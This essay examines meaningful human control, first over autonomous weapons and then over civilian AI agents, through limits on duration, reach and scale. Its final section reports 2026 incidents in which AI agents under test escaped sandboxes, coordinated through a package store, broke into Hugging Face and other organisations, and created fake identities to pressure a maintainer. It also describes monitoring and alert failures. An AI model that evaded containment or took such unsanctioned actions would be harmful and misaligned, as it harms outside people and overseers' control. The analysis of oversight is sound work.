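### Orders given in advance

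If nobody can intervene during the mission, the commander might still exercise control by giving thorough enough orders beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops this idea by analogy with the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became unable to decide. A military "advance control directive" would state what an autonomous system may do during a specified period when humans cannot intervene.

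Besides large numbers of systems acting at once, Devitt considers systems that act too fast for anyone to follow, such as defences against incoming missiles or cyberattacks. She also considers systems that act so slowly that people stop paying attention, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. She suggests that commanders rehearse both kinds of operation in simulation at a human pace. Engineers would slow down the simulated missile defence so that the commander could examine each step, and compress weeks of patrol into a sequence of significant events.

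For the valley, the commander might watch the munition run through several hundred simulated searches in which radars switch off, civilians arrive and a decoy imitates the target. She would then write down what the munition may strike, when it must abort and what it should do if its sensor degrades. Devitt adds that a directive must cover inaction. Her example is an autonomous vessel that finds a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens and must either help, and perhaps reveal its position, or sail on.

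This approach could make the decision to launch much better informed than one based only on the mission's area and duration. It might also keep a long mission under human command, if the commander had rehearsed what was likely to happen and the system reliably followed her directive.

The evidence from medicine gives some reason for doubt, as Devitt acknowledges. Advance directives have helped in some settings, such as with dementia patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they fail to produce the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and people struggle to plan for the many forms an illness can take. Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a person, can be restricted to a limited set of functions and will not change its mind about the agreement. This addresses the risk that the system disobeys, but not the risk that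 it follows an instruction that no longer suits the situation, which is the danger of relying on a judgement made at launch.

The two cases also differ morally, because patients write directives about their own bodies, while the commander's directive puts at risk people in the valley, who have not agreed to it. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders are not risking their own lives, and answers that they still risk legal responsibility and psychological injury. Those risks are real, but the medical analogy gets much of its authority from the patient's consent, and nothing in the military case replaces that consent.

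A directive seems more useful as an addition to limits than as a replacement for them, because the number of situations it must address grows with the length of the mission and the variety of the terrain. Limits on area and time keep that number low enough for rehearsal to cover most of them.

### Is the phrase too vague to guide anyone?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They said it might just shift the argument to what "meaningful" means, or give the false impression that diplomats had solved a problem. They left open whether the concept adds a new legal requirement or only describes how to comply with existing ones. In a statement prepared for a CCW meeting that April, CNAS (2015), the think tank that published their paper, took no position on whether the concept was useful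 or necessary. Cook supports the standard but calls it useless, and possibly harmful, unless someone specifies what it requires in practice.

The word "control" causes trouble, as "meaningful" does. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American argument that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, by reflexively approving each strike it recommends. The United States therefore prefers to speak of human judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is how far people can trust the system to perform as they intended. The commander has no direct control over the valley munition after launch. Any control she retains is indirect and depends on the limits, the testing and her knowledge.

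Roff and Moyes reply that diplomats who fixate on "meaningful" misunderstand its purpose, which is to indicate that governments still have to work out what form of control is necessary. Later authors took up that work. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, for example, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the term as a placeholder and try to give it ethical and legal content. Cook adds that the law of war already relies on principles that are just as open-ended. Proportionality, for instance, has no scale for measuring civilian harm or military advantage.

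This reply justifies using the phrase to organise a debate, but it is less convincing as a reason to put the phrase in a treaty. Courts, manuals and decades of practice have given proportionality some content, while accounts of meaningful human control still differ on ordinary cases. Under all of them, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on lacks meaningful control, and a soldier who aims at a tank he can see has it. But they differ on the munition in the valley. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control would have rejected it in 2014 because nobody can suspend the attack, whereas Horowitz and Scharre would allow it if the commander knew enough.

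Limits on duration and area have the opposite weakness. Anyone can check whether a mission exceeded 90 minutes, but the figure alone doesn't show whether a person was in control. A rule could reasonably use both, with numbers for particular kinds of weapon and the broader standard to explain how to choose them. Replacing the phrase with "compliance with the law" would not remove the vagueness because, as Roff and Moyes point out, the law depends on the meaning of "attack", and armed forces may stretch that word as weapons become more capable.

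### Supervisors with seconds to act

In two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing everyone aboard. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming radar-seeking missile. Crews were supervising the batteries, so the weapons had a human on the loop, but a crew that believes a missile is approaching has only seconds to question the computer's classification.

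A limit on duration would have done little here. Each engagement was over quickly, so even a one-hour cap would have left enough time for both mistakes. The batteries also defended known areas. A narrower rule, such as one that stopped them from firing into corridors reserved for friendly aircraft, might have helped if the aircraft stayed inside the corridors.

Horowitz and Scharre treat the Patriot cases as a real example of the "accountability gap", in which a malfunctioning weapon strikes the wrong target and possibly no human is responsible. The crews had some control over the launches but relied on the system's information about what was in the sky. Cook is stricter about such weapons in general, and counts a system as fully autonomous if it works too fast for an operator to intervene in practice, even when the operator is sitting beside it.

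Two accidents show that supervision can fail badly, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require counting every time crews accepted or rejected the Patriot's recommendations, including the times they chose correctly. International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who have studied air defence more broadly, argue that decades of automation have left operators in a largely passive role, often without the time or understanding to challenge the system. Their case is stronger than one built on the Patriot alone, but it draws heavily on well-known disasters, so it can also explain how control fails but not how often.

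*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, even when there is reason to doubt it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, in an experiment published in 2024. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting and could receive advice from a decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

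The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the experiment cannot show how a trained crew behaves under attack. But it casts doubt on whether a brief introduction to a weapon is a safe compromise between no training and full training, because a short course might give operators just enough confidence to stop checking.

Speed and boredom need different remedies. Shorter shifts may relieve boredom, but they do not give a Patriot crew more time to decide. Devitt also notes in her work on command that people who cannot keep up with a fast system may come to feel powerless and avoid intervening even when things go badly, because they fear being blamed. A crew that cannot keep up needs limits on the weapon's targets and firing area that take effect before the emergency.

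Automation bias can also affect decisions made before launch. If software recommends the search area, search time and target profile, the commander may accept them as readily as a Patriot crew accepts a label on a screen. Planning gives her more time to question the recommendations than supervision would, but this helps only if she uses it.

### Loitering munitions and drones that guide themselves over the last stretch

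The Harpy is a real radar-hunting munition. According to Cook, who takes the figure from Scharre, it can search for up to two and a half hours with no human able to control it, an hour longer than the munition in the valley. That figure describes the weapon's capability rather than how commanders use it. Public descriptions of the Harpy do not establish how large an area commanders normally let it search, how recent their intelligence is or how often it has struck the wrong object.

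The most widely discussed account of autonomous loitering munitions in combat concerns Libya in March 2020. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a UN panel of experts, which reported that retreating forces and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged". The panel attributed this to armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, and said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

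The "or" in that passage makes it impossible to tell which kind of weapon carried out a particular strike. "Remotely engaged" would normally suggest a human operator, and a munition that does not require a data link may still have had one. The passage also gives no search time, area or number of people killed by a weapon acting alone. It supports the claim that such weapons were present in Libya, but it does not show whether limits on duration and area would have protected anyone.

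Bode and Watts have also studied loitering munitions, mainly through public information about existing models. They found growing uncertainty about how people control specific targeting decisions, and raised concerns about the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas. Public information shows more about what manufacturers offer than about how soldiers use the weapons. For example, a munition that can attack by itself may always be used in a mode where an operator approves every strike.

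In Ukraine, the more common development is a small drone that guides itself only in the last part of its flight. A pilot flies it by video and selects a target. Software then follows that target and steers the drone into it, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link near the end. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take about 18 seconds.

The ICRC's definition excludes such a drone, because a person has already chosen the target. The drone would do well on all three factors in Cook's test if the tracking software worked well. The pilot saw the object and its surroundings moments before losing control, so the pilot's judgement has little time to become outdated. The remaining danger is that the software transfers its lock to something else, for example when a military truck passes behind a civilian one.

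Outsiders cannot tell from video of such a strike alone whether a pilot or the software chose the target, so claims of greater autonomy in Ukraine are hard for them to verify. Who chose the target matters more than the length of the flight. If a manufacturer changed the software to pick any vehicle it could find once the link failed, the last stretch could still take 18 seconds and cover 500 metres, but the pilot would no longer have chosen the target.

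## What would duration, area and scale mean for a civilian AI agent?

Each of the ICRC's limits has a rough counterpart for an AI agent. Duration becomes the time an agent may work between human reviews. Area becomes the agent's *reach*, meaning the systems, networks, accounts and credentials it can act on. Scale becomes the number of actions it may take and the number of agents that may run at once. The limit on duration loses the most effectiveness when applied to AI agents, because agents act quickly, one person can start a hundred of them, and what they set up may keep running after the agents stop.

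Suppose a manager at a mail-order company suspects that a website fault charged some customers twice last month. She tells an agent to find the duplicate charges, refund them and email each customer an apology. She gives it 90 minutes and logins to the order database, the payment service and the company's email account, then goes to a meeting. Like the commander in the valley, she has described a kind of target without knowing which ones the software will find. Her description is imperfect, because a customer who deliberately ordered the same lamp twice in one day also has two identical charges.

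| Limit | The munition in the valley | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 90 minutes of flight | 90 minutes before the manager looks at its work |
| Area | A box of 200 square kilometres | Three logins |
| Scale | One strike | A maximum number of refunds, and of agents working at once |
| Type of target | Enemy air-defence radars | Last month's duplicate charges |
| Situation of use | Places without civilians | A test copy of the database |
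| Supervision | None, because there is no radio link | Somebody who can pause the agent |

### Duration: how long until somebody looks?

The munition's search ends when its 90 minutes run out, but the manager will probably come back from her meeting, look at the results and tell the agent to continue. A duration limit for an agent therefore usually caps the time between reviews rather than the total running time. Cook's test for weapons similarly measures the longest time in which nobody can intervene.

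Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long such intervals are in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic timed each turn, which runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

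These figures cover one product, which people use mostly for programming, and they predate the stronger models released in mid-2026. The end of a turn also doesn't guarantee a review, because a user can answer an agent's question without checking its work. Short turns can also add up to many hours of use. In a later analysis of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

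Anthropic calls the length of a turn an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model does the same work in less time, and an agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, that work in parallel. With ten subagents running throughout, a 45-minute turn would contain seven and a half hours of work. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster. If the refund agent's actions sped up by that much, it would do in 90 minutes what used to take 225.

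The commander needs a time limit mainly because the valley changes while the munition flies. An agent's surroundings change too, but its own earlier errors can also cause later ones. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a plan for using agents in the Brazilian armed forces, warns that agents built on language models may perform worse on long tasks as errors accumulate. It therefore recommends intermediate checks and a limit on how far an agent may proceed without supervision. The plan is conceptual and still needs a prototype, but the reasoning applies equally to civilian work. If the refund agent misreads a date format on its tenth action, it may base every later refund on that mistake.

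Reviews reduce how much an agent builds on a mistake, though they don't make the first mistake less likely. If an agent takes 300 actions between reviews and makes a mistake at a random point, it will take another 150 actions, on average, before the next review. A review every 50 actions would cut that to 25.

A munition that has disabled itself does nothing more, but the refund agent's actions can still have effects after its session ends. It may have scheduled a job that repeats the search every night, left a program running on a server, or created a new password for the payment service. Stopping the agent leaves all of these in place, much as a mine stays live after the soldier who laid it has gone home. The agent has also sent the emails, and customers may have acted on them.

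Scattered mines have a timer that destroys them and, as a back-up, a battery that eventually runs flat and disables any mine that fails to self-destruct. A company could copy this by requiring an end date on every scheduled job and issuing logins that expire when the agent's session ends. If a nightly refund job still started after that, the payment service would refuse the refunds. Neither measure can undo an email that has already been sent, so a duration limit also needs a rule for messages, payments and other actions that nobody can reverse.

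### Area: what can the agent reach?

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish what an agent's tools let it do, which they call "agency", from how far it operates without its user's involvement, which they call "autonomy". Developers can adjust the two separately. In one of their examples, an agent that can only use a calculator runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, so it has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy. The calculator agent resembles the warship's gun on its fixed mount, because a narrow reach helps make a long run acceptable in both cases.

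Limiting the munition's flight time also loosely limits the area it can reach, but an agent can contact a server on another continent in less than a second. A time limit therefore barely limits the agent's reach, and the company has to set that separately.

The obvious way to limit an agent's area is to restrict what each login permits. The manager can ask for one login that lets the agent read orders but not change them, and another that allows refunds only on last month's payments. In one respect, such restrictions are firmer than a box on a map, because the payment service checks each request independently of the agent and can refuse it. The munition relies on its own navigation to stay inside the box, so a fault in the munition can take it outside.

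It is harder to know what a login leads to. Many online services let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read the company's email may be able to enter every service that sends its links there. A note in the order database might contain another password. Even a browser that can only fetch web pages can send information out, because the address it requests may contain data. The manager handed over three logins, but the agent can also reach whatever those logins open, so its reach can grow as it works, unlike the commander's box.

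Users also expand an agent's access during a task. In Anthropic's sample of completed Claude Code turns, 12% of the stops were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access. Users who want the job finished have a good reason to agree. The UN drafts' safeguard against a weapon changing its own mission parameters would do little to limit an agent whose user hastily approves each change it requests.

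Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would limit an agent's autonomy based on its model, instructions, tools and operating environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that the agent needs at least a certain amount of user involvement. The outside body would run its own tests and certify the highest level of autonomy allowed. If the developer later added a tool that could alter a database, for example, it would need to renew the certificate.

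This would stop developers from treating an agent as safe in general when it has been tested only with a calculator. But the certificate would cap the agent's autonomy, not its running time or number of actions. Renewal could also become a burden for general-purpose agents, whose users may grant them new logins at any time. Feng and colleagues suggest faster renewals for minor updates, but a single extra login can greatly extend an agent's reach while barely changing its software.

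### Scale: how many actions, and by how many agents?

The earlier model of unforeseen encounters carries over to agents with one change. For the munition, the expected number of encounters grew with area and time, while for an agent it grows with the number of actions. Suppose that one action in 10,000 meets a situation its user did not foresee, such as the customer with two lamps, and that an agent takes 600 actions an hour. Both figures are invented. If the situations arise independently, the chance of at least one is

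1 − exp(−0.0001 × number of actions).

| Run | Actions | Expected unforeseen situations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, half an hour | 300 | 0.03 | about 3% |
| One agent, eight hours | 4,800 | 0.48 | about 38% |
| A hundred agents, half an hour each | 30,000 | 3 | about 95% |
| A hundred agents, 18 seconds each | 300 | 0.03 | about 3% |

With a half-hour limit, the chance of at least one unforeseen situation is 3% for one agent but 95% for a hundred agents. To bring the chance back to 3%, the company would have to stop each of the hundred agents after three actions, or 18 seconds. Reviewing an agent every half hour would not lower the 38% in the eight-hour row, because the agent would start another half hour after each review. The reviews would only help someone notice the problem sooner.

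A duration limit alone therefore restricts very little. A cap on the total number of actions by all the agents together would still work however many there were and however fast they acted.

The independence assumption is optimistic here, as it was for munitions that share software, because a hundred copies of one agent with the same instructions would probably all make the same mistake about the lamps. The company could limit scale at first and loosen the limit as evidence comes in, by letting one agent complete twenty refunds and having somebody check them before starting the other ninety-nine. A commander could rarely do the same, since the first wrong strike may already have killed someone.

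A cap on actions also requires a decision about what to count. Anthropic's study counts "tool calls", or single uses of a tool. One call may correct a spelling mistake, while another may run a script that refunds 5,000 customers. The ICRC avoids a similar problem by treating each object that a weapon engages as a separate attack. A useful cap for the refund agent would count refunds, the money refunded and the people emailed, because the number of tool calls could stay low while the damage grew.

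Someone then has to keep the count. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions of agent activity when they come through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It therefore cannot reliably tell from those requests how long a customer's agent has been running. The company that runs the agents is better placed to enforce a limit, but an outside inspector would depend heavily on its records. The count also has to cover all the agents together. Otherwise, a company could get around a cap of 300 actions per agent by starting another agent, just as an army can fire more shells without breaching the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

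### What may the agent change, and on which system?

For an agent, the closest equivalents to the ICRC's "military by nature" targets may be things its user owns and can restore, such as drafts and files the agent created. The refund agent could prepare the refunds and write the emails, and leave a person to send both. But computing has no counterpart to the legal distinction between military and civilian objects, since a text file may hold a shopping list or the settings of a hospital network.

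Whether somebody can undo an action may be a better dividing line. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify almost a million tool calls on its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the half-hour run of 300 actions would include two or three irreversible ones, which a person could approve one at a time. A hundred agents would produce about 240 in the same half hour, or one every seven and a half seconds, so even requiring approval only for irreversible actions would need a limit on scale.

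An AI model estimated the 0.8% from the context of each call, and the figure is an average over very different jobs. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share would be much higher for the refund agent, whose job is mostly sending money and emails.

The ICRC's restriction on situations of use would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. Developers can do something similar by confining an agent to a test system cut off from real customers. Feng and colleagues suggest that careful development of even fully autonomous agents may be justified in a closed environment, where their actions can't affect the outside world. But a realistic test needs realistic data. If the company copies its order database, the copy will contain customers' real email addresses, and one forgotten connection to the mail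 server could send them the test apologies.

An outsider may also be unable to tell a test from live use. Anthropic could not determine whether anyone executed the financial trades Claude ordered, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations. Unlike an army, which normally knows whether it is firing on a test range, an AI company could therefore struggle to enforce a rule that applied only to live systems, unless its customers told it which systems were live.

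### Who can step in, and how quickly?

Feng and colleagues base their five levels of autonomy on the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and a *consultant* mainly gives it advice and feedback. An *approver* gets involved only when the agent cannot proceed alone, such as when it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. At the highest level the user is an *observer*, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

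The observer, a human on the loop, is in roughly the same position as the sailor beside the automatic gun. Even the highest level includes an off-switch, so the munition without a radio link would not fit anywhere on this scale. Feng and colleagues also stress that the level is a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action.

But at 600 actions an hour, that user would have to approve one every six seconds. Feng and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", in which inattentive users approve things they did not mean to. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit that inattention to gain more autonomy.

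Many users stop approving individual actions. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but people with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

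That is plausible for programming, where people can test the results. The interruption rate is weaker evidence that monitoring prevents harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The rate also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

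Sometimes the agent stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The Pentagon's directive relies on similar behaviour from weapons that cannot keep to their commander's limits. This helps only when the software detects that something is wrong. The refund agent will not ask about the lamps if it treats two identical charges as an obvious duplicate. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

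People were also less involved in complex tasks, where they had some role in 67% of tool calls, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Anthropic regards both estimates as upper bounds.

Anthropic concludes from this that laws should not require a human to approve every action. It thinks such laws would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits from that conclusion. But Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the research service of South Korea's National Assembly, has made a similar argument. The ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, describes Jeong's view that a check after the agent finishes may come too late, while approval at every step reduces the benefit of delegating the work. Jeong would separate actions that a person must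 check beforehand from those the agent may handle alone.

Whether a manager can intervene still depends on speed. If the manager needs two minutes to notice a problem and press stop, one agent takes another 20 actions in that time, and a hundred agents take 2,000. As with the Patriot crews, a human may be too slow to help once trouble starts, so agents need hard limits on what they can reach and on irreversible actions.

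Researchers were debating these questions before such measurements existed. In a short literature review, Anthropic credits Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI with a 2023 paper proposing practices for governing agentic systems. It also says that Mitchell and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy.

Anthropic's data suggest that the relation between autonomy and risk varies a great deal between tasks. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for each. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons. Either task might become riskier if its supervisor left, so the scores don't refute Mitchell and colleagues.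 But they suggest that a single limit on autonomy, like a single limit on time, would be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

### What existing laws require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

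Article 14 sets no limit on how long a system may run, how far it may reach or how many actions it may take. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately verify an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Like the draft measures on autonomous weapons, the article lists what control involves and leaves others to set the numerical limits.

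The words "safe state" could still matter a lot for agents. If the manager stops the refund agent halfway through, some customers may have received an apology but no money, and the nightly job may still be due to run. On a natural reading, ending the session alone would not leave the system in a safe state. The stop procedure would also have to cancel the job and record which refunds were incomplete.

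However, the refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the category covers only specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 14 does not yet apply even to those uses, because the EU postponed the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

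According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, businesses that use high-risk systems will also have to provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An investigator could use the logs to reconstruct how many actions an agent took and which systems it touched, but they don't limit the agent while it works.

South Korea's framework act on AI has been in force since 22 January 2026. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans. Chambers' legal guide, *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, lists human management and supervision, risk management, user protection and safety records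 among the duties for such systems.

How much these duties will constrain agents is uncertain. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January that the government would neither investigate companies nor impose sanctions for at least a year. The government can fine only companies that ignore an order to correct a problem, and fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,300). The newspaper also described high-impact AI as *fully automated* systems in critical sectors and reported the government's view that no domestic service yet qualified.

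The translated definition does not mention full automation. If officials nevertheless apply it only to fully automated systems, a company could take its agent out of the category by adding an employee who clicks "approve". Kang Ji-won, a lawyer whom 김 quotes, points to a related difficulty in lending and hiring, where somebody still has to work out how much an AI system's score influenced an employee's final decision.

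Kang also worries about systems that companies build for themselves. A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that the act's duties do not apply to it because it provides its customers with loans, rather than with AI. Kang wants legislators to rule out that reading. The same argument could exempt many agents that companies build and run internally, even though their actions affect people outside the company.

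Jeong adds that the act does not adequately divide responsibility for an agent's mistakes between its developer and its operator, or explain how victims get compensation. An agent may take many steps in a short time, so it can be hard to find the step that went wrong. Jeong would require records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, but wants the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rules before legislating.

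### Two debates with little contact

The doctrine of meaningful human control has already spread from weapons to civilian technology. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list applications to truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. The specific limits on duration, area and scale seem to have spread much less, and little work from 2026 appears to apply them directly to civilian AI agents.

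The closest research is about armed forces. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) examines agents that analyse intelligence and help manage battles. It argues that the features that make these agents attractive, such as a memory that changes as they work, also make human judgement largely ineffectual in those parts of an operation. It notes that the CCW talks have called for human judgement at or before the deployment of a weapon. That leaves a gap if an agent has already shaped the information the commander relies on. The manager could face a similar problem if a second agent had compiled her list of duplicate charges.

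*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites several works on the ethics of autonomous weapons, so the two literatures have some contact. But opposing full autonomy does not settle how long a partly autonomous agent may run or what it may reach.

Ideas have also moved from civilian AI law to weapons. On 1 September 2026, during the Group of Governmental Experts' meeting in Geneva, PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, held a side event listed in UNODA's programme. It compared the EU and South Korean AI acts to see how "human judgment and control" could work in practice, and what that might mean for the weapons talks. Article 14 of the EU act offers delegates useful language on training, automation bias and stopping a system, but nothing on how long a weapon may search or how far it may go.

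## Would such limits have contained the AI agent incidents of 2026?

A limit on reach would probably have prevented most of the harm in three well-documented incidents of 2026, if something other than the agents had enforced it. A limit on running time would have helped less reliably, because agents left behind messages, logins and software that had effects later. All three began as tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence of how limits fail than of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

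### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each agent was meant to work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without open access to the internet. It could fetch software from a shared internal package store. But agents also used the store to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, and from there they reached Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

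OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

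Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some limits take effect when the task ends, like the 1907 rule that a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. An agent with an impossible task never finishes, so it also needs a rule for stopping when it makes no progress.

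OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic brought down the package store, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

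The Patriot crews in Iraq had seconds to question their computer's output, while OpenAI's staff had weeks. The staff could have stopped the tests, but apparently no rule required them to when an agent crossed a boundary. OpenAI has since introduced one. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

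OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but an alert in June did not stop the earlier test.

### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest of which dated from April.

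In each run, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Neither company noticed until the review in July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed either.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

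Anthropic does not say how long these six runs lasted. The most obvious missing safeguard was a check, before the tests began, that the machines really had no internet connection.

### A British test with an open connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge in a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

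In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nobody was watching the runs with a tool built for that purpose. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already lasted for up to three days.

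| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | Six runs out of 141,006 | Ten runs out of 122 |
| Time | Some agents ran for days | No running times given | Actions over four days |
| Intended reach | Sandbox and package store | Simulated network only | Simulated network, plus internet for downloading tools |
| Actual reach | Internet, Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Internet and three organisations | Internet, including real people and projects |
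| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI's general monitoring |
| Limit most likely to have helped | Stronger containment, and a duty to stop after an alert | A check that the containment existed | A list of approved sites |

### Is a stated limit on reach worth more than its containment?

Anthropic's case suggests that stating a limit that isn't actually in place can be worse than stating none. The models had been told they were offline, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. A commander would be in a similar position if her map wrongly marked a village as a firing range.

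OpenAI had real containment, but it depended on a shared service that the agents could misuse. The M85 bomblet's self-destruct fuze likewise did worse in the field than in tests. Agents make the problem harder because a capable agent may search for weaknesses in its sandbox, whereas a fuze can fail because of passive conditions such as soft ground. A sandbox that contained last year's model may therefore fail to contain this year's. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

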